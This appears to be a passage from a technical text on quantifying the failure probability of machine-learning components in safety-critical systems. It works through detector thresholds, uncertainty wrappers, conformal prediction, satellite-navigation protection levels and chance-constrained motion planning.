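The designer sets the miss probability to the permitted value, solves for *t*, and accepts the resulting false-alarm rate. Suppose a better detector's raw output is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for empty scenes and 4 for scenes with a person. The detector makes one decision per approach, and the fault tree for the hand-fed blade allowed it to miss 0.000475 of approaches.

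| Permitted miss probability | Threshold | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.36 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.67 | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 18% |
| 0.000475 | 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 0.28 | 39% |

The detector can meet its limit, but the blade would stop for nearly a quarter of empty scenes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A detector that separated the two averages by 6 instead of 4 would meet the same limit with false alarms in 0.35% of empty scenes.

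Real detectors show the same trade-off. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small networks on 4,306 images, some with fire or smoke and some without. Each image's score was the highest confidence of any box the network drew. At the common threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%, so the miss rate at a fixed threshold depends on the network. Sandireddy then used half of the images to choose a threshold for each network that met a permitted miss rate, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. For a permitted miss rate of 5%, the median thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420.

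| Permitted miss rate | False alarms, YOLOv8n | False alarms, YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The average miss rate was at or just below the permitted value every time. The steep rise in false alarms at the 1% target comes from fires and smoke that the network scores at or near zero. In some of these images it drew no box, even at a confidence of 0.001, so the only threshold that catches them raises an alarm for every image. Sandireddy also tried ignoring very small boxes as noise. This raised false alarms at the 1% target to about 20%, because some of the hardest images contain only a small, distant fire.

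A designer can also start from costs. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, let the user state λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a detection has a calibrated probability *p* of being real, ignoring it costs λ*p* on average and keeping it costs 1 − *p*. Keeping it is cheaper when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

At λ = 99, the system keeps every detection with a probability of at least 0.01. This is a sensible rule for setting priorities, but it does not limit the miss probability, which also depends on how many real objects get low scores. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a separate limit on misses, which a component with a failure budget needs from the start.

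### Allowing the component to abstain

A component with two thresholds can output "uncertain" for scores between them. In the example, it could output "clear" below 0.70 and "person" above 2.36. The blade stops for "person" and, as a fallback, slows down for "uncertain". Unwarned misses stay at 0.000475. Full stops in empty scenes fall from 24% to 0.9%, and the blade slows down in another 23% of them. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes abstention as turning misclassifications into omission failures, in which the component withholds an answer instead of giving a wrong one.

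Widening the uncertain range reduces unwarned misses but triggers the fallback more often, which lowers availability (here, the share of time in which the machine can run normally). A cap on the number of warnings, like the one for the stop signs, limits this loss.

Abstention also shifts part of the risk to the fallback. In the example, about 5% of people fall in the uncertain range. If slowing the blade fails to protect 1% of them, the failure probability per approach rises by about 0.0005, roughly doubling the total.

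A component can abstain only when something indicates that it may be wrong, so it would output "clear" for every fire that got a score of zero. Uncertainty also differs from danger. A drone's predictions about its course can be uncertain in open air, where a mistake does no harm, and confident when it is heading for a wall. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) found correlations of only 0.449 and 0.517 between predicted uncertainty and actual safety on two datasets, one of them from drones. A safety argument therefore needs a measured rate of failures that occur without warning, and cannot assume that the component will detect its dangerous errors.

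### Uncertainty wrappers

Networks are often poor judges of their own errors, so Kläs and Sembach proposed in 2019 to estimate them from outside. Their *uncertainty wrapper* treats the network as a black box and estimates the probability that its output is wrong from the conditions in which it is working. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how developers build one:

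1. They list factors that could affect the network, such as rain, darkness or the distance to a pedestrian, and find a way to measure each one during operation.
2. They run the network on labelled cases and record whether each output was right.
3. They fit a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the factors, which sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates. The final groups are the *leaves* of the tree.
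4. They run new cases through the tree, chosen to represent the operating domain, and count the errors in each leaf.
5. They replace each observed error rate with an upper bound at a stated confidence level.

In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and outputs that leaf's bound with the network's answer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a different statistical model for automated valet parking, but its way of choosing factors would also suit a wrapper. It takes them from the hazard analysis and fault trees, which ties the estimate to the relevant hazards.

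A small tree for the person detector might give these bounds at 99.9% confidence:

| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Dark, clean lens | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Dark, dirty lens | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

If the machine can tolerate an error probability of 0.002, it runs normally in daylight and uses its fallback in the dark. For a leaf with *m* cases and no errors, the bound at confidence level CL is

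*u* = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/*m*).

With *m* = 200 and CL = 0.999, this gives 3.4%. A rare condition therefore gets a high bound even if the network makes no errors on it. The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 5%.

Groß and colleagues evaluated wrappers on their series of traffic-sign images. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, and made 28 versions of each calibration and test series with different weather, light and dirt. Each leaf had at least 200 cases, and the confidence level was 99.9%. The wrapper for the majority vote also used the number of earlier outputs that agreed with the vote and how certain they were. It gave its lowest bound, an error probability of 0.0072, for 65.9% of cases. A wrapper for single images gave its lowest bound for only about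 half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, which assumes that their errors are independent, produced estimates that were far too optimistic.

The figure of 0.0072 is probably also optimistic, because the calculation treats related images as independent. The calibration images come from 392 series, one for each sign. If the network were always right or always wrong about a given sign, 392 signs without an error would support a bound no lower than 0.017 at the same confidence. The images provide more evidence than that, since the weather and distance vary, but less than their number implies. Calibrating on one randomly chosen image per sign would avoid the problem but give higher bounds.

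Gerber and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale with a simulated car and a standard network for detecting pedestrians. They calibrated the bounds on 402,040 cases at 99.99% confidence and evaluated them on another 400,884. The decision tree hardly ever understated the error rate. Its drawback is that the bounds change abruptly, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different bound from one at 15.1 metres. Five smoother methods removed or softened these steps but scored much worse for overconfidence. The comparison is probably unfair to them, because the overconfidence measure groups cases that have the same estimate. Smooth methods give almost every case its own estimate, and the observed error rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1. Even so, the tree is the better choice for a safety argument, because an assessor can check the count behind every bound.

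*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) also divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, but keeps updating the estimated failure probability for each one with data from operation. If the system puts the probability of rain at 60%, a success or failure counts as 0.6 of a case for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs. These estimates are Bayesian averages, which are less cautious than a wrapper's bounds. After 998 cases without a failure, and with a neutral starting assumption, the estimated failure probability is 0.001, whereas a wrapper's bound at 99.9% confidence would be 0.0069. An engineer should not compare the Bayesian average with a limit that requires a confidence bound.

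### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose a network at the blade gives probabilities for "person", "trolley" and "empty", and the set may omit the correct answer in at most 5% of cases (α = 0.05).

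1. The developer collects *n* = 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, the developer calculates a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.80.
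4. For a new image, the component outputs every label whose score is at most 0.80, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the network gives "person" 0.55, "trolley" 0.35 and "empty" 0.10, the set is {person, trolley}. The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The set contains the truth whenever that position is among the first 95, so

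P(truth in set) ≥ 1 − α = 0.95.

Like overall accuracy, this guarantee can hide missed people if most images are empty, so the calibration cases should all contain a person. Sandireddy does the equivalent for fires, taking the scores of *n* images with fire or smoke and setting the alarm threshold at the ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋-th lowest. The guarantee then limits the miss rate directly.

A detector that must find several objects in an image can be partly right. For this, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, build on a generalisation that controls an average loss, such as the share of objects missed. Let *L*ᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case *i* at setting λ (here a measure of caution, not a price), and let *B* be the highest possible loss. The rule picks the least cautious setting for which

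(Σ *L*ᵢ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the next case has the largest possible loss. Andéol and colleagues use this approach to set an object detector's confidence threshold, and then to set the margin around each bounding box and the set of possible classes.

### Exchangeability and whole runs

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same operating domain meet this condition. Consecutive video images do not, and neither does a new case from a foggy morning if all the calibration cases come from weeks of clear weather.

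When a component makes many related decisions in one run, the developer can treat the whole run as one case. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a monitor that repeatedly checks a robot's actions. A false-alarm rate of 1% per check would interrupt 63% of successful runs if each had 100 independent checks. Calibrating on complete runs limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on unsafe runs to decide when a robot that might spill a bottle should hand over to a fallback controller.

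*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a warning that tells a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre. The researchers simulated an aircraft with uncertain characteristics until they had 50 runs in which sideways acceleration reached the safety limit of 0.5 g. From each run, they took the observation made 0.25 seconds before the limit was reached. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compares it with known safe and unsafe states. They repeated the process with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested on 500 runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely warning stayed below the permitted rate.

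The simulation confirms the statistics, but the design is not yet practical. A quarter of a second leaves a pilot almost no time to act, whereas Pai allowed pilots three seconds to react on a taxiway. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated ones.

### The number of calibration cases

With *n* calibration cases, conformal prediction cannot give a useful set at an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1). If α is smaller than that, the position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is *n* + 1, one beyond the end of the list. The only set with a guarantee then contains every label, and the only safe alarm threshold raises an alarm for every image. The minimum is therefore

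*n* ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Permitted error rate | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.002 (the stop-sign example) | 499 |
| 0.000475 (the blade's budget) | 2,105 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 |

The flight-test monitor, with 50 unsafe runs, cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a guarantee that is also limited by the number of runs. If *k* of *N* simulated runs violate a safety condition, it guarantees a violation rate of at most (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so 9,999 runs without a violation support a bound no lower than 10⁻⁴.

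When the calibration set is the minimum size, its single worst case sets the threshold, so one mislabelled image among 9,999 can severely reduce the component's availability. In the fire dataset, a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers was labelled "smoke", so the image's score of zero counted as a miss.

The minimum is also too small for a requirement with a confidence level, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that a single calibrated predictor can fall well short of the guarantee. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the component's true error rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 10%. With 9,999 cases and α = 10⁻⁴, it has a 37% chance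 of exceeding 10⁻⁴. A developer who sets the threshold at the lowest score needs about 30,000 cases to be 95% confident of meeting 10⁻⁴. Their paper proposes a correction that provides a stated confidence level for a single predictor. The stop-sign requirement, with its confidence level of 0.9999, needs such a correction or a separate test.

### Average coverage and coverage for each kind of input

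*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. Conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over the operating domain, so high coverage on easy cases can offset low coverage on hard ones. In Sandireddy's test with a permitted miss rate of 5%, the two networks missed less than 1% of the images with both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would miss most often when a warning is most useful.

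The effect is larger in bad weather. Taylor and colleagues allowed a road-object detector to miss 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% in fog, and with a threshold set on clear-day data, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate back within 20%, but at night this produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. A driving system could hardly act on so many false detections, so this detector is better judged unsuitable for driving at night.

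Separate calibration is still the right way to meet a bound on each subgroup, because it exposes such conditions before anyone relies on the component. It multiplies the data required, since four conditions at 10⁻⁴ need at least 9,999 cases each. The component must also recognise the condition it is operating in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone. If the condition is uncertain, the component can use the lowest of the thresholds that might apply.

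### Missed sets and hazards

A set that excludes the true label is not always dangerous. If a person is near the blade, the set {trolley} is wrong but harmless as long as the blade also stops for trolleys, while the set {empty} would be dangerous. A correct set can also lead to an accident if the set is {person, empty} and the controller keeps the blade turning because "empty" is the more probable label. The controller should therefore stop the blade unless the set contains only "empty". With that rule, and with calibration on images of people, the guaranteed error rate is an upper limit on the probability of an unwarned miss.

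When a component predicts a position, the prediction set is a range or a region. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to a box around it and uses the runway's corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The box must contain the whole runway. The paper's two networks scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1% when a detection also had to contain the whole runway.

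They therefore enlarged each box by a margin calculated from calibration images. They allowed a total error rate of 0.3, or 0.075 for each of the four sides. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, above the guaranteed 70%. The average margins were only 7 to 12 pixels, and the score that requires full containment rose to 53% to 57%.

An error rate of 0.3 would be far too high for a landing aid if every box that missed part of the runway were a hazard. But cutting off two pixels at the runway's edge may not affect the calculated position, while cutting off a corner may make it unusable. An engineer would have to trace these errors through the position calculation and any later checks to find how often they endanger the aircraft. The margin also does not help when the network fails to detect the runway, so that failure needs its own limit.

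In some systems, a prediction set that omits the true answer is even less directly connected to an accident. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) presents a method for predicting faults in track circuits, which detect trains on a section of railway line. The method outputs a set of likely fault types with a permitted error rate of 1%. If the set omits the real fault, a technician may look in the wrong place and the repair may come late. Whether that endangers a train depends on how the track circuit behaves when it fails, which the error rate does not cover.

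## Planning and positioning with predicted distributions

Some components output a probability distribution for a physical quantity, such as an aircraft's height or a pedestrian's position two seconds from now. The designer can then put the permitted failure probability into the formula that decides what the machine does. Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft and many motion planners for robots and cars work this way. Both rely on the far tails of the distribution, where there is the least data to check it.

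### Integrity risk, alert limits and protection levels

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates its position from them. Clock errors, the upper atmosphere and reflections from nearby objects distort the distances, so the position is always slightly wrong, and a pilot in cloud cannot see by how much. EGNOS, a European system, monitors GPS from a network of ground stations and broadcasts corrections, along with bounds on the errors that remain. *EGNOS SoL SDD*, the document that defines its safety service, uses these terms:

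- The *alert limit* is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without a warning.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay before that warning.
- The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning in time.
- The *protection level* is an upper bound on the current position error, which the receiver calculates from the permitted integrity risk.

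The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the figures for each type of operation. These figures are for a Category I precision approach, which EGNOS supports down to a height of 200 feet. At that height, the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing.

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
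| Vertical alert limit | 10 m to 35 m (EGNOS uses 35 m) |
| Vertical accuracy, 95% of the time | 4 m to 6 m |
| Risk of losing the service unexpectedly | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% |

The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015), by American and European navigation experts, classes an undetected error beyond the 35 m vertical limit as hazardous. Because that limit is generous, ICAO also caps the probability of a vertical error above 10 m at 10⁻⁷ per approach when everything is working, and the probability of one above 15 m at 10⁻⁵ when something has failed.

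The receiver cannot measure its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is lower, the receiver provides guidance. If it is higher, the receiver withholds guidance and the pilot uses other instruments or abandons the approach. This fallback reduces availability but is safe. The danger is an error above the alert limit while the protection level is below it. With an alert limit of 35 m and a protection level of 20 m, an error of 25 m is misleading but not yet dangerous.

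If the vertical error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the protection level is

PL = *K*σ,

where *K* is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds, in either direction, with exactly the permitted probability. Mimouni, Maliet and Antic (2023), in *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs*, give the standard value for a precision approach as 5.33. It corresponds to a risk of 10⁻⁷, half of the total for the approach. The value of σ changes during the flight as satellites rise and set:

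σ² = Σ *s*ᵢ²σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the distance to satellite *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the effect of that error on the calculated height.

| σ | Protection level | Result with a 35 m alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.0 m | Guidance |
| 6 m | 32.0 m | Guidance |
| 7 m | 37.3 m | No guidance |

The highest acceptable σ is 35 / 5.33 = 6.6 m. Under a normal distribution, reducing the allowed risk a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁹, raises *K* only to 6.11 and the protection level by only 15%.

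An approach lasts about 150 seconds and the receiver typically calculates a position every second, so the error has many chances to exceed the bound. The aviation standard treats all errors within six minutes as identical, so it counts only one chance. Mimouni and colleagues point out that this is the most optimistic assumption. Counting one independent error every six seconds, or 25 per approach, gives *K* = 5.88 and raises the first protection level in the table from 16.0 m to 17.7 m. They prove that this *K* is high enough for normally distributed errors, however correlated the errors are. Assuming independence was optimistic for redundant cameras, but it is cautious here because a single bad position is enough to cause a failure.

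### Overbounding

Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution out to one case in ten million. Suppose the vertical error usually has a standard deviation of 1 m, but in one case in 1,000, perhaps during a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, the standard deviation is 3 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.004 m, which gives a protection level of 5.35 m if the error is assumed to be normal. The actual error exceeds this level with probability 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 750 times the permitted 10⁻⁷.

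An ordinary calibration check would not find the problem, because the error falls outside the nominal 95% range in 4.95% of cases, almost exactly the expected 5%.

Engineers therefore replace the true distribution with a wider one, a practice called *overbounding*. As Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, define it, the cumulative distribution functions must satisfy

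*F*(bound) ≥ *F*(true) for errors below zero,

*F*(bound) ≤ *F*(true) for errors above zero.

On each side of zero, the assumed distribution must make errors beyond any given size at least as likely as they really are. In the example, the protection level has to rise to 11.7 m, which corresponds to an assumed standard deviation of 2.2 m. Beyond 11.7 m the assumed tail drops below the true one again, so this bound works for a risk of 10⁻⁷ but not for 10⁻⁹. Maliet and colleagues explain that any normal bound on a heavier-tailed error eventually drops below the true tail, so in practice engineers require the bound to hold only up to a point somewhat beyond the specified risk.

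The receiver also has to combine the errors from several satellites. Bounds on the separate errors give a valid bound on the position error if the errors are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with one peak at zero. Maliet and colleagues' method doesn't require symmetry or a single peak, but it gives a larger protection level. For a risk of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, the increase is 14% with ten sources of error and 84% with a hundred.

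They still need independence, which Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* describes as virtually never true. Atmospheric delays and reflections from the same building affect neighbouring signals alike. The article concludes that in practice engineers can only assume the conditions for a guaranteed bound hold. It also warns that using a normal bound beyond the range of the data is very optimistic when the observed tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution.

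A bounding distribution whose shape better fits the errors can be less conservative. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) combines two distributions, one for the centre and one for the tails. For symmetric heavy-tailed errors, this reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with a single normal bound.

Service records suggest that the bounds in use are very wide. According to the *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) from ESSP, which operates EGNOS, the vertical error at 27 monitoring stations never exceeded 40% of the protection level for precision approaches. If the errors had exactly followed the assumed normal distribution, they would have exceeded that fraction about 3% of the time. The 40% result is better evidence than the absence of errors above the protection level, because the stations' records cover at most 5.7 million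 periods of 150 seconds. A system with a true risk of 10⁻⁷ per period would be expected to fail only 0.6 times in that many periods.

The margin reduces availability. During the peak of solar activity, ESSP suspended the precision-approach service north of 60° from November 2024 to February 2025 and did not fully restore it until July.

### Protection levels for a neural network

A camera and a neural network could provide a similar bound when satellite signals are jammed. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find points on a runway and state the uncertainty of each. They added a consistency test from satellite navigation that rejects faulty outputs, but did not calculate protection levels. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based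 Pose Estimation*, supply that step:

1. The network outputs the pixel position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for it.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain those pixels, given the runway's known dimensions.
3. The system calculates where the corners would appear from that position, and rejects the image if they are too far from the network's outputs.
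4. If the image passes, the system calculates a protection level for each direction.

The protection level has one term for ordinary noise and one for a fault that the test missed:

PL = *k*σ + *g*λ.

The first term works as it does in a satellite receiver. In the second term, λ measures the inconsistency a fault causes among the corners when the test has the permitted probability of missing it. The factor *g* converts this inconsistency into a position error, assuming the most harmful fault.

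Bruvik and colleagues permit an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and split it equally between noise and faults. They assume that the network misplaces each corner with probability 10⁻⁴, so one of the four corners is wrong in about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of images. The test must therefore miss a fault with probability no greater than 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴), or about 1.2%.

They calculated the bounds for a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a noise of one pixel.

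| Points used | Distance to runway | Orientation of the aircraft | Bound along the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 corners | 2 km | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 4 corners | 2 km | Known from other sensors | Under 140 m |
| 4 corners | 1 km | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 30 points | 1 km | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m |

Only the last of these would fit within the 40 m horizontal limit for a Category I approach. The lateral and vertical bounds are much tighter, at about 2.5 m and 6 m from 2 km away when the orientation is known. But the permitted risk is 50 times higher than ICAO's, and it applies to a single image instead of a whole approach.

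The assumed fault rate matters more than any of these distances. Satellite operators have years of records on satellite faults, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable records exist for networks that locate runway corners. With four corners, the test can handle only one fault at a time. If each corner is independently wrong with probability *p*, the probability that two or more are wrong is about 6*p*². This is negligible at *p* = 10⁻⁴, but at *p* = 0.0013 it uses up the entire allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁵, so no finite protection level exists.

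Independence between the faults is also doubtful, because one fault the paper describes, a misidentified runway edge, would displace two corners at once. If that happened in one image in 100,000, it would use up the permitted risk by itself. More points would help, because the test could then handle two simultaneous faults.

Adding more points does not help if they all shift together. For example, if the network outlines a parallel taxiway of similar shape instead of the runway, the points agree with each other and the test passes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well as its outputs, which might reveal some of these errors. Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure fault rates and test the method on real runway images. Until then, their numbers are the bounds that would apply if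 the assumptions held.

### Chance-constrained planning

A car or robot moving among people must predict where they will be over the next few seconds. *Stochastic trajectory prediction* gives a distribution of future paths instead of a single one. The output may be a normal distribution of the person's position at each future moment, widening with time, or a set of possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a predictor might give a pedestrian at the kerb a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of crossing.

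A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a collision under this distribution. The planner looks for the fastest or smoothest path that satisfies

P(collision at step 1, or step 2, …, or step *T*) ≤ δ.

This joint probability is hard to calculate, so many planners use *Boole's inequality*, which states that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

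P(any collision) ≤ P(collision at step 1) + … + P(collision at step *T*).

It is therefore enough to keep the collision probability at each step below δ/*T*. With δ = 0.001 and 50 steps, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per step.

Suppose the predicted gap between a robot and a pedestrian at step *k* is normally distributed with mean *m*ₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and a collision occurs if the gap falls below zero. The constraint becomes

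*m*ₖ ≥ *z*σₖ,

where *z* = 4.11 for a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If σₖ is 0.5 m, the robot has to plan an average gap of at least 2.05 m. This is the protection-level calculation again, except that only errors in one direction matter.

*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) points out that limiting the collision probability for each obstacle separately does not control the probability of hitting at least one of them. With ten pedestrians, δ has to be divided among 500 combinations of pedestrian and step. Each combination gets 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the gap grows to 2.3 m.

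The value of δ also needs a unit of exposure. If the 50 steps cover five seconds, an hour contains 720 such periods, and a car whose plans always reached the limit of 0.001 could have 0.72 collisions an hour. The real figure would be lower because the car replans as people move, but to guarantee 10⁻⁷ per hour from the constraint alone, δ would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per plan.

### Why the split is conservative, and how to share the risk

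Boole's inequality holds whether or not the events are related, but it counts a collision once for every step at which it occurs. If a pedestrian walks faster than predicted at step 20, they will probably still be ahead of the prediction at step 21. In the extreme case, the same futures lead to a collision at all 50 steps, and the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, one fiftieth of the limit. If the steps were independent, the probability of a collision would be 0.0009995, just under the limit of 0.001, so almost all of the excess caution comes from ignoring the dependence between steps.

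Finer time steps make this worse by counting the same collision more often, while coarse steps can miss a collision that happens between steps. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* warns that overestimating the risk can leave the planner with no acceptable path, so the robot freezes.

Equal shares also require a larger gap than necessary at the steps where the robot is close to the pedestrian. Suppose these are only five of the 50 steps. The planner can give the other 45 steps 10⁻⁷ each, which uses 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the 0.001 total, and divide the rest among the five close ones. Each close step then gets about 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its required gap shrinks from 2.05 m to 1.77 m. The distant steps now need a gap of 2.6 m, but the robot is already at least that far away.

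A planner can find such shares automatically. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) builds on an iterative method that Ono and Williams published in 2008. Its planner starts with equal shares and then reallocates them. According to an earlier paper on the same planner, *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018), it estimates the collision risk at each point on the path, compares it with that point's share, replans where the risk is too high, adjusts the shares and repeats these steps.

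Uneven shares reduce the waste but still ignore the dependence between steps. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) run several planners in parallel with different risk limits, estimate the actual risk of each finished plan, and choose the least cautious one that stays below the threshold (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*).

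Sampling avoids the split. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses random samples and includes the split only as a baseline. To check one fixed path against δ = 0.001, a planner can draw complete futures from the predictor. If about 3,000 are drawn and none contains a collision, that gives 95% confidence that the path meets the limit. If the planner used the same samples to choose the path, it needs more, because the path may avoid collisions only in those samples.

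A less cautious calculation also removes a hidden safety margin. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) warns that some approximations underestimate the collision probability and can lead to unsafe plans. For example, treating a robot as a single point leaves out collisions with its sides. Before replacing Boole's inequality with a tighter estimate, an engineer should check that the excess caution was not compensating for such errors.

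### When the predicted distribution is wrong

Protection levels and chance constraints both limit the failure probability only under the assumed distribution. A designer who wants a bound that the error exceeds once in a million cases might set it at 4.89 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is larger than the assumed one, the error will exceed the bound more often than that. The last column shows the effect of the same mistake on an ordinary 5% bound.

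| True σ divided by assumed σ | Actual probability, one-in-a-million bound | Actual probability, 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.0000087 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.000046 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 0.014 | 0.33 |

Underestimating σ by a factor of two makes the strict bound fail 14,000 times as often as it should, but the 5% bound only about seven times as often. The planner with 50 equal steps is also sensitive to underestimating σ. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than predicted, the limit on the total collision probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.016.

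A wrong standard deviation is easy to detect. If it is underestimated by 20%, about 100 of 1,000 recorded errors would fall outside the 95% range, instead of 50. A wrongly predicted tail is much harder to detect, as the satellite example showed.

A designer can avoid assuming any particular shape. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and standard deviation:

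P(gap ≤ 0) ≤ σ² / (σ² + *m*²).

For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵, this requires an average gap of 224 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 m, the robot would have to stay 112 m away from the pedestrian, compared with 2.05 m under a normal distribution. Nearly all of the apparent safety at 2.05 m therefore comes from the assumed shape of the tail. Conformal prediction can instead set the margin from recorded errors, but this limit would require at least 49,999 calibration cases.

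When predicting people's movements, omitting a behaviour is a more serious error than getting σ wrong. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 turns back into the road to pick up something they dropped, and the predictor assigns this zero probability. If the planned path passes through that spot, the collision probability is up to 0.005, five times the permitted 0.001. Reducing δ may not help, because the calculated risk there is already zero. Widening the predicted distribution, as engineers do for satellites, would cover the missing path only by blocking much of the road.

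Satellite navigation has some protection against unforeseen errors because ground stations monitor the satellites and warn receivers about faulty ones. Nothing similar warns a planner that its prediction of a pedestrian's movement is wrong, so the planner needs a separate safeguard that does not depend on the prediction, such as emergency braking triggered by the person's measured position.

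## Demonstrating the failure probability by testing

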